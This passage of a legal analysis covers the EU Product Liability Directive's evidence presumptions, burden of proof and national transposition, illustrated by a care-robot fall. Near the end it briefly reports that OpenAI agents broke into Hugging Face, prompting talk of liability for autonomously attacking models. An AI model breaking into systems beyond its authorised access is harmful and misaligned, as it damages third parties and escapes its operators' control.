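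The paragraph allows a court to presume defectiveness, the causal link, or both. Suppose that a defect is 60% likely and that, if there was a defect, it is 60% likely to have caused the fall. The chance that a defect caused the fall is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If the court presumes both, the man wins even though his account is probably wrong.

A court could reach that result by taking the questions in order. It would presume the defect because it is 60% likely, treat it as a fact, and then presume causation because that is 60% likely if the defect exists. Recital 48 seems to favour this approach, since it deals with difficulties in proving the defect separately from difficulties in proving causation. The manufacturer could reply that a causal link between the defect and the fall cannot exist without a defect, so the link is only 36% likely and the condition is not met. The words of Article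 10(4) allow either reading.

The problem is smaller when the same evidence supports both defect and causation. If the log is evidence that the arm opened before the man moved, an early release would almost certainly have caused the fall. If the probability of causation is 95%, the combined probability is 57%.

### Whether the burden of proof is reversed

In 2022 the Commission considered fully reversing the burden of proof, so that the producer would have had to prove that its product was not defective and did not cause the damage. It rejected this option because of the liability risks for manufacturers and the possible harm to innovation. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that the package it chose instead, which included disclosure, presumptions and looser limits on claims, would raise compensation by €0.2 million to €43.5 million a year.

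According to recital 48, Article 10(4) eases the claimant's task "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", but EuroCommerce and Freshfields warn of a "de facto" reversal. The table uses the robot example to test the two views. It assumes that the standard of proof is 90% for whichever party bears the burden, that "likely" means more than 50%, and that only the defect is in dispute. The percentages are illustrative and describe the court's view after hearing both sides.

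| Likelihood of a defect | Ordinary burden of proof | Article 10(4) | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Manufacturer wins | Manufacturer wins | Manufacturer wins |
| 40% | Manufacturer wins | Manufacturer wins | Claimant wins |
| 60% | Manufacturer wins | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |
| 95% | Claimant wins | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |

On these assumptions, recital 48 is right. Article 10(4) lowers the standard of proof for the man, but he still loses if a defect is less likely than not. The result in the 40% row, however, depends on whether the court considers the manufacturer's evidence before presuming a defect. Under Article 10(4), the court must consider "all the relevant circumstances", which should include that evidence. If a court instead presumed a defect from the man's evidence alone and then required the manufacturer to disprove it with 90% certainty, the manufacturer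 would lose at 40%, and the critics would be right.

Freshfields also fears that courts will too readily call a case excessively difficult in order to avoid taking evidence. The risk is realistic because such a finding takes less work than a long expert inquiry. The requirement that the difficulties persist despite disclosure only partly reduces this risk, since disclosure does not oblige the court to appoint an expert.

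The critics have a better case on the presumptions in Article 10(2). These place the burden of proof on the defect on the manufacturer, and any remaining doubt counts against it, but only if it has withheld evidence or the claimant has proved a breach or an obvious malfunction. An accident alone is not enough. Rimkutė describes the presumptions as a third element of strict liability, alongside the absence of a fault requirement and the short list of defences.

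### Calls for guidance and for easier proof

Business groups now mainly want clearer terms. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Business leaders and lawyers warned at a roundtable in March 2026 that inconsistent national laws could fragment the single market and increase the risk of litigation. The request for guidance is reasonable because Article 10 leaves many terms open. *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025), a book on the reform, reports broad agreement among its contributors that the new rules on disclosure and proof create uncertainties. Guidance would not bind the courts, though, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the terms mean.

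The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform suggests that member states define the terms themselves and set explicit evidential standards for showing excessive difficulties. Such standards would be hard to reconcile with recital 48, under which the claimant does not have to prove the difficulties. A strict national definition could also violate the directive's maximum harmonisation.

Consumer groups wanted to go further than Article 10. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued in its response to the Commission's consultation (2022) that the burden of proof should shift. The German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) made reversing the burden of proof the first of its core recommendations in *Necessary system update* (2022). Its head, Ramona Pop, said in the press statement *Product liability* that consumers have hardly any chance of proving a defect, especially in connected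 devices, which are a "black box" to many of them. In the Commission's consultation, 95% of consumer organisations, NGOs and members of the public agreed that technically complex products make proof difficult, compared with 38% of business respondents.

Article 10 addresses much of this complaint, but only for claimants who can gather enough evidence to make a defect likely. The man with the care robot would benefit from a full reversal of the burden of proof if the evidence persuaded the court only that a defect was 40% likely, for example because the log was lost through nobody's fault. But a full reversal would also make manufacturers pay for many accidents that their products did not cause, especially when even the developers cannot explain what a learned control system did.

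## National law at the December 2026 deadline

Member states must write the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions into national law by 9 December 2026, a step known as transposition. They can choose the form of these laws, but because Article 3 sets maximum harmonisation, the content may depart from the directive only where the directive allows it.

### How many states have acted

By 4 December 2026, at least four of the 27 member states had adopted their laws.

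| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law published | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Most of the table comes from *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, which counted only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as having finished transposing the directive by late summer. Germany and Austria have taken further steps since then. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, reports that the German parliament, the Bundestag, passed its act on 8 October and that it was published in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. Austria's justice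 ministry took comments on a draft until 12 November, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December.

The number may be higher than four, because Reed Smith also expected Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt laws in the autumn. Such counts quickly become outdated. On 24 June, Faegre Drinker listed Lithuania among the states without significant progress, and the Lithuanian parliament passed its law the next day.

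The European Commission can act against states that miss the deadline. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply. In September 2026 it sent letters to 18 states over a single set of electricity market rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The Court of Justice can eventually fine a state that still does nothing, but the injured person receives none of the money.

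### The German act

Germany is replacing its Product Liability Act of 1989. The government's bill of February 2026 puts disclosure in section 19 and the presumptions in section 20. Some wording may have changed before the vote, since the Bundestag's legal affairs committee issued its own report and recommendation (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*).

Faegre Drinker describes the German draft as a one-to-one transposition of the directive. The bill's evidence rules stay close to the directive's, but two differences could matter in court.

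Article 10(2)(a) of the directive mentions only a failure to disclose evidence under Article 9(1), whereas section 20 presumes a defect if the defendant disobeys a court order. The man with the care robot would therefore need to obtain an order before he could rely on this presumption, even if the manufacturer had ignored his request. The order would also help him because it would specify the evidence, so the manufacturer could hardly argue later that the three missing seconds of the log were not included.

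The other difference is in the rule on excessive difficulties. Under the first two paragraphs of section 20, a defect or causal link is "presumed", but under the third, which transposes Article 10(4), the court "assumes" it. According to the bill's explanatory notes, the claimant then only has to prove that the defect or causal link is probable. The German government seems to read Article 10(4) as lowering the standard of proof rather than reversing the burden of proof, which is consistent with recital 48.

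The bill does not repeat the defendant's right to rebut the presumptions, but German civil procedure already allows a party to disprove a statutory presumption. Courts will probably treat the "assumption" as rebuttable too, because the directive also lets the defendant rebut a presumption made under Article 10(4).

Neither section applies to most claims for injuries caused by medicines in Germany, because Section 21 leaves those claims to the German Medicines Act, which has its own liability rules. The 2024 directive permits this because the German rules are older than the 1985 directive.

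### What Germany expects disclosure to cost

The bill estimates that disclosure will cost the courts of the German states about €35,000 a year and companies about €26,000. Of some 752,000 court cases a year, the government guesses that about 10,000 concern product liability, and it assumes that someone will request disclosure in 10% of those. It then allows 30 minutes of court time and 40 minutes of company time for each of the 1,000 requests:

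- courts: 1,000 × 0.5 hours × €69.30 = €34,650;
- companies: 1,000 × 0.67 hours × €38.60 ≈ €26,000.

The government therefore expects disclosure to remain the exception, but it gives no data to support the 10% figure. The share will probably be much higher in lawsuits about AI systems, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

The estimate of 40 minutes per request is hard to believe. A company that has to search three databases for error reports, redact its trade secrets and explain its error codes would need days. If the average request took 40 hours, the annual cost to companies would be sixty times as high, at about €1.5 million, though still only about €1,500 per request. The estimate also excludes lawyers' fees and the larger cost that DIHK fears, that of complete documentation from the development phase onwards.

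### Differences between national laws

Article 18 of the directive lets states, under certain conditions, deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. An AI developer in Finland will therefore not be able to escape liability by proving that no known test could have revealed a dangerous behaviour.

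According to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have also proposed removing the word "excessive" from the condition of "excessive difficulties" in Article 10(4). The directive does not expressly allow this change. Claimants might then need to show only that proof is difficult. The lawyers ask whether this is compatible with maximum harmonisation and expect that courts may have to decide.

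If the final laws really lower the threshold, they conflict with Article 3, which bars different rules even when they favour claimants. But a national law does not have to copy the directive word for word, and Finnish and Swedish courts must interpret their laws in line with the directive as far as possible. They could easily read "difficult" as "excessively difficult", so a claimant who relies on the lower threshold could lose that advantage on appeal. The practical difference may be small, because recital 48 already makes the condition fairly easy to meet for AI, and the claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

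Faegre Drinker reports another departure from the directive in Sweden, whose draft omits mandatory safety requirements from the test of defectiveness. The firm concludes that the draft broadens liability, but this omission seems more likely to narrow it. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, and claimants could lose that argument.

The directive's disclosure rules will change procedure more in some countries than in others. Some states are writing new rules for product liability cases, while others rely at least partly on existing ones. Belgium's government acknowledges that Article 9 of the directive goes beyond Article 877 of the Belgian Judicial Code, as Reed Smith notes. Article 877 allows, but does not require, a judge to order someone to produce an existing document if there are serious, specific and consistent indications that they have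 it. Under the directive, a defendant must disclose evidence once the claimant meets the conditions, and may have to compile a new document from its records. Article 877 also applies to third parties, so it remains useful against a company that is not a defendant, such as the supplier of an AI model.

### When a state misses the deadline

Suppose the man with the care robot lives in a country that has not transposed the directive, and he sues a private manufacturer. He cannot rely on Articles 9 and 10 directly, because a directive binds states and cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. The Court of Justice ruled this in the Faccini Dori case (C-91/92) of 1994. Paola Faccini Dori had signed a contract at Milan's central station for an English course and changed her mind a few days later. An EU directive gave consumers a right to cancel such contracts, but Italy had not transposed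 it in time. The Court pointed to two other remedies, which would also be open to the man.

One option for the claimant is to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, which national courts must do as far as possible once the deadline has passed. If judges are free to weigh the evidence, they could treat the manufacturer's refusal to hand over the log as strong evidence of a defect, much as Article 10(2)(a) requires. They could also apply existing rules on document production generously. But courts cannot interpret a national law in a way that contradicts its clear words. If a statute says that the claimant loses when a defect remains in doubt, a judge may be unable to make the manufacturer lose instead.

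The other remedy is to claim compensation from the state. The claimant must show that the directive was meant to give him rights, that the state's breach was sufficiently serious, and that the breach caused his loss. The Court ruled in Dillenkofer (C-178/94) that failing to transpose a directive on time is always serious enough. Causation would be much harder to prove. The man would have to show that he would have won if Articles 9 and 10 had applied. If he lost because he never saw the robot's log, he would have to persuade a second court of what would have happened if he had asked for it under Article 9. The manufacturer, which may still have the log, would not be a party to that case.

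The rules are more favourable to claimants if the defendant is a public body, such as a state hospital that built its own robot. Claimants can rely directly on a clear and unconditional provision of a directive against the state.

A delay of a few months may harm few people, because injuries and lawsuits usually come well after a product's release. A late law could also apply retroactively to products released since the deadline. Januschewsky advises Austrian software companies to act as if the new law already applied, which seems sensible for both reasons.

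### Which products the new rules reach

The directive applies to products that reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old directive continued to apply only to products released before 9 December, so neither seemed to cover a product released on that day. A correction in May fixed the date. The German bill had used the correct date three months earlier.

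Which rules apply depends on when the product reached the market, not on when the accident happened. If the man's robot had reached the market in June 2026, the old rules would apply to a fall in 2029, and he could not use Articles 9 and 10. Most AI products in people's homes will remain under the old rules for some time, unless their manufacturers change them substantially.

Under recital 40, a substantially modified product counts as released again at the time of the modification, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. Product safety law determines which changes are substantial. If it sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the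 risk.

Suppose the manufacturer of the June 2026 robot sends out an update in March 2027 that lets the robot help people walk downstairs. The original risk assessment covered only lifting people out of bed, and a fall on the stairs is a new hazard. The updated robot therefore counts as a product released in March 2027, and a man who falls on the stairs in 2029 can use Articles 9 and 10. An update that only corrected the battery display would not have this effect.

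Continuous learning could have the same result without any update. The robot might adjust its movements after every lift and, after several months, lift much faster than it ever did in the manufacturer's tests. But if the manufacturer foresaw that change in its original risk assessment, the modification is not substantial and the old rules still apply. The manufacturer could therefore argue that it expected the robot to learn this way, but it would then have to explain why it accepted the risk.

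The claimant may also need the robot's logs to show when its behaviour changed, and so whether the directive applies, but he can demand them under Article 9 only if it does. Courts could avoid this circularity by ordering disclosure once he has shown that a substantial modification is plausible. The German bill adds some uncertainty because its transitional rule, section 23, does not mention modified products, so German courts would have to interpret it in line with recital 40.

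### Harms outside the directive

Articles 9 and 10 do not apply to claims for discrimination, privacy infringements or pure economic loss, which remain subject to other laws. Section 21 of the German bill leaves liability under those laws unaffected. It also preserves ordinary negligence claims against manufacturers, which require proof of fault.

This hurts some claimants more than others, depending on the harm. The job applicant rejected by a screening system because of her sex can sue the employer, and EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she shows facts that suggest discrimination. The investor with the faulty trading program has no comparable help. He generally has to prove a breach of contract or negligence, and national procedure determines whether he can see the program's records.

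The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 together with the new product liability rules, would have helped with some of these claims. It covered fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law recognised. For AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, a court could have ordered the developer or user to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit. The court would have presumed that a defendant who disobeyed such an order had breached its duty of care.

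The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. If the claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, and the fault had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered this link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The investor would have benefited only after proving fault, which is often the hardest part.

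The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, citing in that year's work programme "no foreseeable agreement" among the legislators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, opposed more regulation and argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

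Kokalari's argument leaves the question of compensation open, because the AI Act sets safety duties that authorities enforce but does not entitle an injured person to damages. A breach of the Act may still help a claimant under Article 10(2)(b) of the new directive. Van Sparrentak's comparison also has a weakness, because the directive already treats an AI product that injures someone much as it treats the charger.

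Her demand to cover testing addresses a gap in the directive. Stanciuc reports that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, because only human beings can. The directive also does not make developers liable for AI systems they have neither put on the market nor put into service.

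### Published judgments and the 2030 evaluation

Article 19 of the directive requires member states to publish final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts in product liability cases, in easily accessible electronic form. The German bill includes an estimate of about 2,000 appeal judgments a year and at most 200 from the Federal Court of Justice. It requires the courts to remove or replace the parties' names. These judgments should gradually show how courts interpret "plausibility", "likely" and "excessive difficulties".

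But the duty does not cover first-instance judgments or cases that the parties settle, and many disputes over disclosure will end in one of these two ways. A manufacturer ordered to hand over its test results may prefer to settle, and the public would then learn nothing about the order or the results.

The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. Few final judgments will be available for the first evaluation, because four years is a short time for a product to reach the market and injure someone, and for the lawsuit to pass through two courts. Even fewer will come from states that transposed the directive late.
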